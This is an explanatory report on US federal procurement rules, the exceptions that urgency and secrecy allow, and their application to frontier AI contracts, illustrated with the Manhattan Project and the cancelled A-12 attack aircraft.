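# Government procurement and oversight of frontier AI under urgent or classified contracts

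## How governments normally buy, and which rules urgency and secrecy suspend

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods, services and research from private suppliers. Officials are spending other people's money, and suppliers usually know much more about their own costs than officials do, so most countries have rules that make suppliers compete, limit what they can charge and let outsiders examine the deal. In the United States, those rules are in a handful of statutes and in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which nearly every federal agency follows. The statutes also let an agency skip many of the rules when a need is urgent or secret. The US government has used exemptions like these for some of its largest technology projects, from the atomic bomb to the Covid-19 vaccines.

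Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are a recent addition to the list. In July 2025 the Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with four leading AI companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200m, the most it may cost. The obligation, which is the money the government has actually committed so far, can be far smaller. The four agreements fall outside most of the rulebook, which is easier to understand after following an ordinary purchase from the advertisement to the audit.

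### Competition and protests

By default, US federal agencies buy through full and open competition, in which every qualified supplier may bid. An agency advertises what it needs on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, and scores the offers against criteria it published in advance. To buy from a single chosen supplier (a "sole-source" award), officials must show that the purchase falls under one of seven exceptions set by Congress and justify the choice in writing. Larger awards need approval from more senior officials.

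Congress has just loosened that last step. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, raised the approval limit for sole-source awards from $10m to $100m, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*. So a $60m award without competition should need approval from a less senior official than it did in 2025.

A losing bidder can protest to the agency, a federal court or GAO, which must decide within 100 days. If the bidder files with GAO quickly enough, the agency must freeze the contract until GAO decides, unless the agency finds in writing that the work cannot wait. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. GAO told Congress in November 2026 that agencies had fully carried out every recommendation in fiscal 2026.

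Few protesters win outright. National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report* (2026) counts 1,587 cases filed in the year and 412 decided on the merits, of which GAO upheld 43, or about 10%. The more telling figure is 50%, the share of protests that brought the protester some relief, mostly because the agency backed down and corrected something before GAO ruled. (Agencies do not have to say why they did.)

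Protests delay new contracts, and an incumbent supplier can profit because the agency often extends its old contract in the meantime. According to Taft, the 2026 act lets the Pentagon withhold up to 5% of what the incumbent earns from such an extension, and the incumbent forfeits that money if GAO dismisses its protest as groundless. A rival will protest only if it knows the contract existed and thinks it should have won, so secrecy can prevent protests even when the protest rules are unchanged.

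### Who pays when the job costs more

The next choice is how to pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier gets an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs, usually plus a fee, and how the parties set that fee affects the supplier's incentive to control costs.

Suppose both sides estimate that a job will cost $100m. The table shows the outcome under three contracts if the job costs $90m, $100m or $150m.

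| Contract | Job costs $90m | Job costs $100m | Job costs $150m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $110m | Government pays $110m; supplier earns $20m | Government pays $110m; supplier earns $10m | Government pays $110m; supplier loses $40m |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $8m | Government pays $98m; supplier earns $8m | Government pays $108m; supplier earns $8m | Government pays $158m; supplier earns $8m |
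| Cost plus 8% of actual cost | Government pays $97.2m; supplier earns $7.2m | Government pays $108m; supplier earns $8m | Government pays $162m; supplier earns $12m |

The two cost-based contracts pay the supplier the same fee if the estimate is right, but different fees if it is wrong. With a percentage fee, the supplier earns eight cents on every dollar it spends, even if that dollar is wasted, so the $50m overrun raises its fee by half and finishing $10m under the estimate reduces it. Federal law bans percentage-fee contracts for both military and civilian agencies.

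A fixed fee removes the reward for waste but does not penalize it. The supplier in the example earns $8m whether it is careful or careless, and an overrun even helps it a little, because the extra work covers part of its rent and head-office salaries. The government's main protection is a clause that releases both sides from their obligations once costs reach the estimate. The supplier has to warn the agency that money is running out, and the agency then decides whether to add more or stop. In practice, the agency may have to choose between paying $50m more and being left with a half-built system.

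Governments use cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for research because nobody can estimate its cost with any confidence. A supplier asked to name a fixed price for something that no one has built will refuse, pad the price heavily, or guess too low and be unable to finish. Cost plus a fixed fee lets the work start while the government bears the risk of overruns. Incentive contracts lie between fixed-price and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, with the two sides splitting savings and overruns in a ratio they agree at the start.

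The current administration wants agencies to use cost reimbursement far less. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, a presidential order of April 2026, made fixed prices the default across the government. A contracting officer who wants any other payment type must justify it in writing to the head of the agency, who must also approve it in writing for Pentagon contracts worth more than $100m. Research and early development of major systems need the justification but not the approval, as do contracts that support the response to an emergency, a major disaster or a military contingency. An urgent purchase can thus use cost reimbursement with less senior scrutiny than a routine one.

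### Cost data, auditors and public notice

When several suppliers compete, the government can compare their bids to judge roughly what a fair price is. When only one bid is likely, the supplier must disclose the facts behind its price, such as subcontractor quotes, labour rates and past costs. The statute, published on the government's GovInfo site, requires the supplier to certify that these facts are "accurate, complete, and current". If they were not, the government can recover the overpayment with interest, and the supplier may face a fraud claim.

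The threshold for requiring certified cost or pricing data rose from $2.5m to $10m for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026, as Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains. Older contracts keep the $2.5m threshold, even for later modifications. Some summaries give the old threshold as $2m, its level before an inflation adjustment. Below the threshold, officials must still judge whether a price is fair, and they may ask for uncertified data to help them.

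Some suppliers don't have to give the government certified cost data, whatever the contract's value. Commercial products have long been exempt, on the theory that the market has already tested their prices. Section 1826 of the 2026 act added what the Pentagon calls nontraditional defence contractors, roughly those that have not recently done work under the full federal cost accounting rules. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), Dan Ramish said they are also exempt from the rules on which costs the government will reimburse and from the requirements for their accounting and other business systems. The section took effect without needing a regulation, and most companies that qualify do not yet know it, according to McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026). The label can cover large companies as well as start-ups,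 and Microsoft is classed as nontraditional in the data behind GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

The federal cost accounting standards, which make suppliers charge costs to contracts consistently, now also apply to fewer contracts. The threshold rose from $2.5m to $35m on 1 October 2026. The board that sets the standards expects them to cover about 60% fewer business units but still more than 90% of the money, according to Mondaq's *CAS Board Raises Contract Thresholds To $35 Million And Eliminates CAS 407*. By contrast, the Pentagon told its buyers in an August 2026 memorandum to seek actual costs in any negotiation of $10m or more, whether or not the law requires certified data. Buyers may well get the same data this way, but without the certificate the government loses its special right to a price cut if the data turn out to be wrong.

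The Defense Contract Audit Agency, the Pentagon's contract auditor, can review a supplier's proposed price before signature, its accounting systems, and, on cost-reimbursement work, its bills. Fixed-price contracts leave much less to audit because there are no costs to reimburse. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards* reports that in October 2026 the agency's director co-signed a statement that suppliers may keep what they save on fixed-price work once the price is fair. Audits of cost-reimbursement bills continue. Under a September memorandum, officials can no longer routinely open optional reviews of a supplier's business systems and need a written finding of a specific, material risk, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026).

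The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigates waste and fraud and reports to both the department and Congress. GAO audits programmes for Congress and can examine a supplier's records under most negotiated contracts. Both usually get involved after the government has committed the money. They can embarrass an agency and recommend changes, but neither can cancel a contract.

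Congress learns about purchases mainly through the budget, which it approves, and through specific notices. For example, one of the seven exceptions to competition lets the head of an agency waive competition in the public interest, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The public can read award notices on SAM.gov. Agencies have also had to announce large awards separately, but proposed rules would make those announcements optional, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

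The proposal is part of a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. By September 2026 the government had issued eight of the rewrite's 12 proposed rules, and nearly all agencies were already using the new text through temporary deviations, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). On 9 November a senior budget official still described the work as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

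The proposed FAR overhaul would generally give individual contracting officers more discretion. When the government cancels a contract, for instance, the officer would decide whether to audit the supplier's closing bill, whereas large bills are now audited automatically. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* says that protests would move from GAO to the agencies, which is probably an overstatement. The passage it quotes is only about raising confidence in agency-level protests, and Womble Bond Dickinson's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026) finds the core protest system largely intact. GAO's power to hear protests also comes from a statute, which a regulation cannot repeal.

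### What each exception removes

An agency can use at least five separate exceptions to the ordinary procurement rules for "emergency" or "classified" contracts, and these exceptions remove different checks.

| Exception | When an agency may use it | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency exception | "Unusual and compelling urgency": delay would cause serious harm | The open invitation to bid and, usually, advance notice | Offers from as many suppliers as practicable; a written justification, though it may follow the award; normally a one-year limit; protests and audits |
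| National security exception to competition | Revealing the need itself would compromise national security | The open invitation to bid | Offers from as many suppliers as practicable; a written justification; cost rules and audits |
| Unpublished classified notice | The notice would disclose secrets | Advance publicity, and often any public trace of the award | Competition among suppliers with security clearance; cost rules and audits |
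| Other transaction agreement | Mostly research and prototypes, under conditions set by statute | Most standard procurement rules, including certified cost data, cost accounting standards and most protests | Whatever terms the two sides negotiate; fraud law; GAO access to records under many larger agreements |
| Special access programme | Ordinary classification would not protect the information well enough | Most of the people who could look: rival suppliers, most auditors, most of Congress | The procurement rules, on paper; a few cleared auditors; restricted reports to Congress |

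Poor planning does not count as urgency, so an agency that lets a contract run out cannot lawfully use the resulting rush to justify the urgency exception. Classification alone does not excuse an agency from competition either. If several companies hold the right clearances, the agency should make them compete, in secret if necessary. The secret contract to repair Iraq's oil fields illustrates how officials apply the urgency exception in practice.

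Agencies can use other transaction agreements without an emergency or a need for secrecy. Congress first let the Pentagon use them in 1989, for research projects at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production. The parties negotiate the terms from scratch, which can attract companies that find federal contracts too slow and burdensome. GAO found that the Pentagon's obligations under these agreements grew from $1.8bn in fiscal 2016 to over $18bn in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Secretary made them the default for programmes on the department's software track. If the Pentagon chose the supplier of a prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can order full production from the same supplier without holding another competition.

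GAO has warned that these agreements can weaken oversight of costs, and the Pentagon's own conduct supports the warning. Of 18 weapon systems GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly because, officials said, those contracts show them more of the supplier's costs and lower the risk of overpaying. The Pentagon cannot say whether the agreements deliver more than ordinary contracts, because it does not systematically track which prototypes led to standard production contracts.

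Special access programmes work differently from everything else in the table. They are classified programmes open only to named people, with their own restricted reporting to Congress. The A-12 attack aircraft is the case to study. Nearly every procurement rule still applies to these programmes, but the rules constrain them much less than the text suggests when nobody is in a position to protest a contract or no auditor has clearance.

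An agency can also combine these exceptions. If it signs an other transaction agreement for a classified prototype and publishes nothing, the agreement lacks the standard terms and outsiders don't know they are missing.

### What a frontier AI purchase consists of

All of these checks grew up around things that a supplier builds to order and then hands over, such as ships and buildings. A frontier model fits badly. In most cases the government never receives the model at all. It buys some mixture of five things:

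- access, which is the right to send requests to a model, under a licence or at a metered price, while the model itself usually stays in the supplier's control;
- customisation, which can mean further training on government data, different safeguards, or connections to the agency's own systems;
- engineers, whom the supplier lends to the agency to make all this work, some of them with security clearances;
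- computing, the chips on which the model runs, in a commercial data centre or on a classified network;
- updates, as new versions of the model replace old ones.

After signing, the supplier may retire the version that the agency tested, tighten or loosen a safeguard, reassign its best engineers, or ration computing when demand is high. In its sample of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO found that most of the contracts were for services. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems thought the quality of the vendor's service mattered more to results than the quality of the algorithms. GAO also warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Inspecting an AI system on delivery, as an agency would inspect a truck, therefore gives limited assurance about its later performance.

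Cost checks are also hard to apply. A developer will normally have paid for training the model before the government buys it, and it sells much the same service to everyone, so it can treat the model as a commercial product and avoid submitting certified cost data. Officials are left to compare its prices with what other customers pay. Fixed-price contracts also give agencies less control over total spending. Under the proposed rewrite, agencies could buy metered services such as cloud computing as firm-fixed-price purchases, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). If the same applies to AI models, the price of each request will be fixed but the total bill will depend on use. An agency whose staff use the model five times as much as planned will have an overrun even though no supplier missed an estimate.

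Speed is a strong reason to skip the ordinary process. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and that by then they are no longer buying innovation. An official at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, compared today's AI suppliers to the search engines of the early 2000s and advised against committing to the next AltaVista. Even a careful competition, if it is slow, can easily choose a model that is outdated by the time the contract is awarded.

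Buying quickly tends to weaken the contract terms that apply after signing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help local communities write disaster plans. It could not meet its deadlines through a new contract, so it placed an order under an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Its officials told GAO that they then had no way to require the vendor to test the system after the award.

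## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army's Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, who had managed much of the Army's domestic construction, until a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. It cost more than $2bn. The Army chose its main contractors without bidding, agreed to pay whatever the work cost and told very few members of Congress what the project was for. The bombs worked, and people who want governments to buy technology fast and in secret have cited the project ever since, lately in proposals for a state-run AI project.

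### Contracts without bids

Congress passed the First War Powers Act on 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. It allowed the president to exempt war agencies from the laws on making and amending contracts. Nine days later, *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) freed the War Department, which ran the Army, from having to advertise contracts, hold competitions or require performance bonds. The department could have contractors start work on a letter of intent, pay them in advance, and amend a signed contract without getting anything in return if it judged that the change would help the war. The Navy and the Maritime Commission got the same powers.

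The order kept some limits. It did not permit contracts at cost plus a percentage of cost, and it capped fixed fees at 7% of the estimated cost unless Congress had set a different limit. Suppliers had to warrant that they had paid nobody a commission for winning the contract. Departments had to report their contracts to the president at least every three months and publish what they safely could, but secret contracts went into a separate report that the order exempted from publication.

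Without bids, Groves had to choose firms himself and then talk them into the work. He wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium plant, but in October 1942 some of the project's scientists told him they would design and build it themselves if he gave them fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. In a passage from his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), reprinted on the blog Isegoria, Groves calls the idea absurd, since construction took 45,000 workers at its peak.

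### DuPont's one-dollar fee

DuPont did not want the job. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, its engineers found no assurance that the process would work. Even on favourable assumptions, they thought regular production might start in 1945, and they rated the odds as poor. Groves told the company that the president wanted the work done and that it could affect the outcome of the war. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, the DuPont executive Crawford Greenewalt said that it then became "a question of patriotic duty". Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, the day before scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract later replaced the letter.

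DuPont's fixed fee was one dollar because its leaders feared being called a "merchant of death" again, as critics had done over the company's profits from the First World War. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, the company also refused any patent rights. In exchange, it asked for the greatest possible protection against losses, because nobody could predict the hazards, and the government agreed to pay all the costs.

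DuPont therefore gave up its profit, and the government took on nearly all the financial risk. Like any contractor on a fixed fee, DuPont had no financial reason to economise. Its one-dollar fee was unusual, though. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the uranium plants, earned a monthly fee that rose with the number of production units it operated, and other large contractors also took ordinary fees.

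Groves recalled in his memoir that DuPont received its one-dollar fee soon after the war, and that government auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* instead reports that DuPont waited years for the dollar because the government took so long to close the contract. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the refund story is probably better known because it is funnier.

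### Where the money went

When Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December 1942, he had a report from Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, that itemised about $500m of spending, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The project eventually cost more than four times that. The best-known cost breakdown, which runs to the end of 1945, is in *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the Atomic Energy Commission's official history. Hewlett worked from classified files and said that commission officials could alter his text, which is more of a worry for the book's judgements than for its cost figures.

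| Item | Cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant for uranium, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $512m |
| Electromagnetic plant for uranium, Oak Ridge | $478m |
| Plutonium plant, Hanford, Washington | $390m |
| Oak Ridge town, utilities and headquarters | $156m |
| Special operating materials | $103m |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs | $74m |
| Research and development | $70m |
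| Oak Ridge laboratories and thermal diffusion plant | $43m |
| Government overhead | $37m |
| Heavy water plants | $27m |
| Total | $1,890m |

The two big uranium plants received more than half of the Manhattan Project's money, and Los Alamos received about 4%. The project's spending was mostly on building factories rather than on research.

Spending on factories was so high partly because Groves built plants for competing processes. Nobody knew in 1942 how best to make the fissile material, so he pursued plutonium and several ways of separating uranium isotopes at once. He could not wait for the research to finish, so designers had to fix the plans for full-scale plants while all the processes were still unproven. Everyone involved expected later findings to force changes.

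Running several technical routes side by side partly substituted for competition between bidders. Groves could compare the contractors' plants and shift money and people to whichever was doing better. Having more than one route also helped in 1944, when scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their planned gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. They could still use uranium in a gun-type bomb, and they redesigned the plutonium weapon around a different mechanism. But pursuing several routes was very expensive. By the end of 1946 the Army had stopped almost all production at the $478m electromagnetic plant because gaseous diffusion enriched uranium more cheaply.

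### Auditors at the plants

A contractor working at cost has to prove what it spent. In general, the company paid its workers and suppliers, then submitted vouchers with the payrolls and invoices attached, and Army auditors checked them at the site. The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-a-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1945) was their manual for supply contracts of this kind, and it covered the evidence that GAO would later demand. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, settled the government's accounts at the time and could reject a payment after the Army had made it.

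To cope with the war, Comptroller General Lindsay Warren began sending GAO auditors to war plants in August 1942 instead of having the plants mail their paperwork to Washington. At the peak they worked at nearly 300 locations, according to GAO's history of itself, which does not name any of the bomb plants among them. GAO's staff probably did work at Oak Ridge and Hanford, because these were among the largest cost-reimbursement sites in the country and on-site auditing would have suited secret plants, since the vouchers never had to leave. It is unclear how closely they looked, because GAO ended the war with a backlog of about 35 million vouchers from all its work.

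Roosevelt's order did not require contractors to open their books to GAO. President Truman's 1951 *Executive Order 10210* (Truman Library) added that requirement to emergency contracts, for subcontractors as well as main suppliers.

Some controls were very strict. Because copper was scarce, the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver to wind the enormous magnets in the electromagnetic plant. Army guards and accountants tracked the metal through every stage, and after the war workers burned floorboards to recover the dust. They returned all but a few millionths of the silver. To buy up foreign uranium ore, however, Groves paid $37.5m into an account that was exempt from the usual audits and held for a joint American and British trust.

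In late 1944 Groves also commissioned the Manhattan District History, a 36-volume record of the project's administration and science. Its stated aim, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, was to tell the average reader "just what the Manhattan District did, and how, when, and where". Although that aim does not mention an investigation, it is reasonable to think Groves expected to need the history for one, since he ordered it months before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, while congressmen were already complaining about waste. The history was a weak outside check because his staff wrote it and the Army made only a handful of classified copies.

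Some officials expected an inquiry if the bomb failed. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy for Roosevelt, warned him in March 1945 that spending was nearing $2bn and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had sent an aide, Jack Madigan, to see whether the project was wasting money. As the story goes, Madigan told him that if the bomb worked, nobody would investigate anything, and if it failed, nobody would investigate anything else.

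### Keeping Congress out

The War Department needed Congress to fund the bomb without debating it. Groves explained the method in 1965, in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. If an ordinary purpose needed $50m, the bill would include $55m, and by prior arrangement the extra $5m would go to the bomb. Other money came from surplus construction funds and from a budget line for speeding up military production, which Patterson controlled. According to Groves, the leaders of Congress told the other members not to ask questions.

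Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that by February 1945 members of Congress were growing restless about a project that employed 120,000 people and about which they could learn nothing officially. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the Army had spent $1.2bn on the project, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, had been asking to visit for a year and now threatened to demand an investigation. When they met, Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended giving Engel a rough list of costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being".

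Truman was the more serious threat, because investigating war contracts was his job. As a senator from Missouri, he chaired a special committee on defence spending, the Truman Committee, which in June 1943 began asking about the land the Army was buying near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford plant. Groves had Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephone Truman. The blog post *Truman* (2005) reprints part of the transcript, in which Stimson calls himself one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the matter. Truman gave way at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry Truman*, he did so on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility.

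Truman did not stay away for good. His committee later decided to send someone to Pasco, but the War Department refused, and Stimson complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance. Groves overstated when he said in 1965 that Truman knew nothing about the project until he became president. In July 1943, Truman had written to a friend that the Hanford land was for a plant to make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. He seems to have learned roughly what the plant was for, but nothing about how the Army was spending the money.

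The War Department told a few members of Congress about the project when it needed their votes. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June, more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the plants. Congress authorised $800m for the project in 1944 with most members unaware of it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a reporter who traced the funding. Five members of the House, including Engel, toured Oak Ridge in May 1945, about ten weeks before Hiroshima. Congress's consent therefore rested on seven members who knew the project's purpose in 1944 and a somewhat larger group who knew there was something they should not ask about, and none of them was in a position to question a contract.

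### Why it worked, and whether it would again

The bomb is good evidence that secret, cost-reimbursed work without bidding can succeed, but much weaker evidence that such work usually succeeds or that the secrecy helped. Atomic Archive's history calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Secrecy plausibly sped up the work, but it is harder to believe that giving a few more senators security clearance would have slowed it much, since the War Department briefed seven members of Congress in 1944 with no obvious delay.

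The project's success was unusually easy to check. The government could measure how much enriched uranium or plutonium a plant produced, and an explosion would show that a bomb worked. Groves could see trouble early without relying on contractors' accounts of their own progress. The government also owned what it paid for. DuPont had no patents from the project and no claim on Hanford, and when it wanted to leave after the war, General Electric took over running the plant. A contractor has less power to raise its price later if the government can replace it.

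Patriotism mattered to DuPont, but it did not restrain wartime suppliers in general. Warren told a Senate committee in June 1946 that "everybody and his brother" had been out to get the government during the war, and that the government had given away untold billions when renegotiating contracts, according to a caption in the Truman Library (1946). Time reported that, in a report to Congress on contract settlements, he accused agencies of improperly paying out many millions through fraud, collusion, ignorance and excess generosity. GAO's history quotes him as saying that the usual answer to his complaints during the war was "So what? We're in war". His criticisms concerned war contracts as a whole, which used the same powers and often the same type of contract as the bomb project.

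Fear of a later investigation probably led officials to keep better accounts. They expected the project to become public after the war, so they could not assume that nobody would ever read their records. But Madigan's joke points to a weakness in that discipline. If success would excuse everything, officials had reason to spend whatever made success more likely, and Groves did. The project met its technical goal at more than four times the cost itemised in 1942, and nobody can say how much of the difference was waste.

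A fair test of the Manhattan Project's contracting methods would include projects that people do not cite. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, points out that no other country's wartime bomb effort succeeded. Those programmes had smaller budgets, and some had to contend with enemy armies or bombers, so they are poor tests of a contracting method. A better comparison is Canol, a pipeline the War Department built during the war to carry oil from Canada's far north to a refinery in the Yukon. It was urgent, began in secrecy, and used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts without competitive bidding. It cost about $134m and closed after running for roughly a year. Truman's committee was able to examine Canol, in 1943, and concluded that the Army should never have started it, but the War Department finished it anyway.

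## The A-12 attack aircraft, 1988–1991

The US Navy wanted to replace its ageing A-6 with the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 it hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the aircraft together. Three years later Dick Cheney, the Defense Secretary, refused to spend more on it, and the Navy cancelled the contract after paying $2.7bn and receiving no aircraft. It was the largest weapons contract the Pentagon had cancelled at that point.

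The A-12 was a special access programme from the start, so very few people could see its papers. Otherwise, the Navy bought it more carefully than Groves had bought the atomic bomb. Two teams of companies competed, and the winners accepted a price ceiling and had to report their costs every month. Those reports pointed to an overrun almost a year before the contractors admitted it.

### The price ceiling

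The Navy used a fixed-price incentive contract, in which the two sides share an overrun up to a limit and the contractors bear the rest. The Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the terms. The target cost was $3.981bn and the target profit $398m, for a target price of $4.379bn, and the ceiling price was $4.777bn. Between target and ceiling, the Navy would bear 60% of any extra cost and the contractors 40%.

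Under the usual formula for such contracts, the government pays the actual cost plus the target profit, minus the contractors' share of the overrun, up to a ceiling. If the work had cost $4.4bn, or $419m over target, the contractors' 40% share of the overrun would have been $168m, reducing their profit from $398m to $230m. The price would have reached the ceiling at a cost of about $4.64bn, and the contractors would have paid all costs beyond that.

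| Final cost | Navy pays | Contractors' result |
|---|---|---|
| $3.98bn (target) | $4.38bn | $0.40bn profit |
| $4.40bn | $4.63bn | $0.23bn profit |
| $4.78bn | $4.78bn | No profit |
| $5.4bn (contractors' last estimate) | $4.78bn | $0.6bn loss |
| $7.5bn (Navy's last estimate) | $4.78bn | $2.7bn loss |

GAO (1991) describes the sharing as starting at the target price instead of the target cost, which would have been harsher on the contractors for costs below the ceiling. In both versions, the contractors paid all costs above the ceiling.

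The Navy bore more financial risk than the table suggests, because it paid as the work went along. Each month it reimbursed 80% of the contractors' costs, and it released the other 20% when they reached a milestone such as a design review. If the expected final cost rose above the ceiling, the rules required smaller monthly payments. Both companies wanted cash, so they had a reason to keep their estimates low. Auditors later calculated that by July 1990 the Navy had overpaid them by $227m, mainly because it relied on estimates that were too low.

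### Who saw the overrun

The contractors' monthly reports compared the budgeted cost of the work they had finished with its actual cost. By late 1990, each dollar spent on the A-12 had bought about 71 cents' worth of planned work. Analysts use this ratio to forecast a project's final cost. If the ratio is getting worse, a forecast based on the project's whole history will be lower than one based on the most recent months.

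Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's lead cost analyst on the A-12, began work on the programme in August 1988. Her office's practice was to include only the whole-life average in written reports. Her supervisor told investigators that this gave the programme manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program", according to a teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants. In early 1989 she estimated the final cost at $4.575bn and warned that it might reach $5bn. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, the programme manager, reported $4.12bn to his superiors that February. In July she forecast that the contract would exceed the ceiling by more than $200m, but in August he repeated his May figure of $4.415bn. He expected the contractors' performance to improve.

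Tom Hafer, a budget analyst in the Pentagon comptroller's office, visited McDonnell Douglas that August. He found no production under way and less than half of the tooling finished. He sent the programme office about six pages of questions. It refused to give him a copy of the answers because the A-12 was a special access programme, so he had to read them on the premises without taking notes. D'Angelo could show him cost data but had orders not to discuss them, so she confirmed his reading of the numbers with a slight nod. Hafer still worked out that the contract would exceed the ceiling by at least $500m. The comptroller withdrew his draft budget decision after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, objected to it.

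In December 1989 Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programmes, including the A-12. D'Angelo had instructions to give the review's cost analyst only the official figures. In January members of the Pentagon's independent cost group visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Security rules required them to hand their notes to the company before leaving. The company lost one set, then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

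Gary Christle ran the Pentagon office that routinely checked cost reports on large contracts. Abba (2026), who was an analyst there, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the A-12's classification had kept the staff from seeing its reports. The office got access on 26 March 1990. Within a day or two, Christle concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1bn. The inspector general credited him with also spotting a one-year delay, although the Pentagon's research director objected that the analysis had not covered the schedule.

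Betti did not pass the warning on with any urgency. He thought Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new only because the programme had kept his office out. Secrecy therefore delayed his analysis and gave Betti a reason to discount it.

At briefings Cheney attended on 28 March and 5 April, officials mentioned the overrun, but nobody presented it as a reason to stop. On 13 April Betti called the heads of the two companies, who reassured him. The chief executive of General Dynamics later told investigators that he had seen some risk of exceeding the ceiling by $100m to $300m, which he thought the companies could absorb. Four days after the calls, Betti sent Cheney a memorandum in which he gave the contractors' view and left out his own staff's. According to GAO, Cheney told Congress on 26 April that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that development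 would finish under the ceiling.

The contractors may have told the Navy before Cheney testified on 26 April that they were at or over the ceiling. In a briefing on 10 May, Elberfeld said they had acknowledged this on 25 April, but in his written statement to investigators he dated their first admission to 4 May.

Elberfeld then tried to alert his superiors. *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that his supervisor, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take a problem to Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, without a solution, in case Cann imposed one that Calvert disliked. Elberfeld's proposed briefing shrank to a two-page paper and then to one page, and Calvert told him not to bring it when they met Cann to discuss buying the first production aircraft. On 31 May the Navy ordered six of them for about $1.2bn. The next day the contractors formally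 told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and miss some of its specifications, and that the overrun was more than they could absorb.

### The Beach report

The Navy secretary, Lawrence Garrett, ordered an inquiry under Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer. Beach's team interviewed about 60 people and reported in November 1990. Beach found that the existing controls could have revealed the trouble if people had used them properly. He thought the contractors should have disclosed the overrun during Cheney's review and that Elberfeld's forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. Abba says one admiral had held back bad news so that it would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

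Beach was a Navy official investigating the Navy. Christle was on his team and drafted its recommendations on cost control, so the report was unlikely to play down the value of Christle's work. The inspector general reviewed the same events, judged Beach's account accurate and adopted all his recommendations.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency had resident offices at both plants despite the secrecy, but Beach found that they had skipped essential checks on the contractors' cost systems and bills. Contracting officers at the plants had also failed to compare the bills with the physical progress of the work. Both failures could have happened on an unclassified programme. Secrecy made more difference at headquarters, where the programme office could control what sceptics such as Hafer saw. Christle needed only a day or two with the reports, so a cleared outsider could probably have given a warning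 in the summer of 1989. That warning might have been ignored, since Betti had Christle's figure for three weeks before Cheney testified and did not make anyone refute it.

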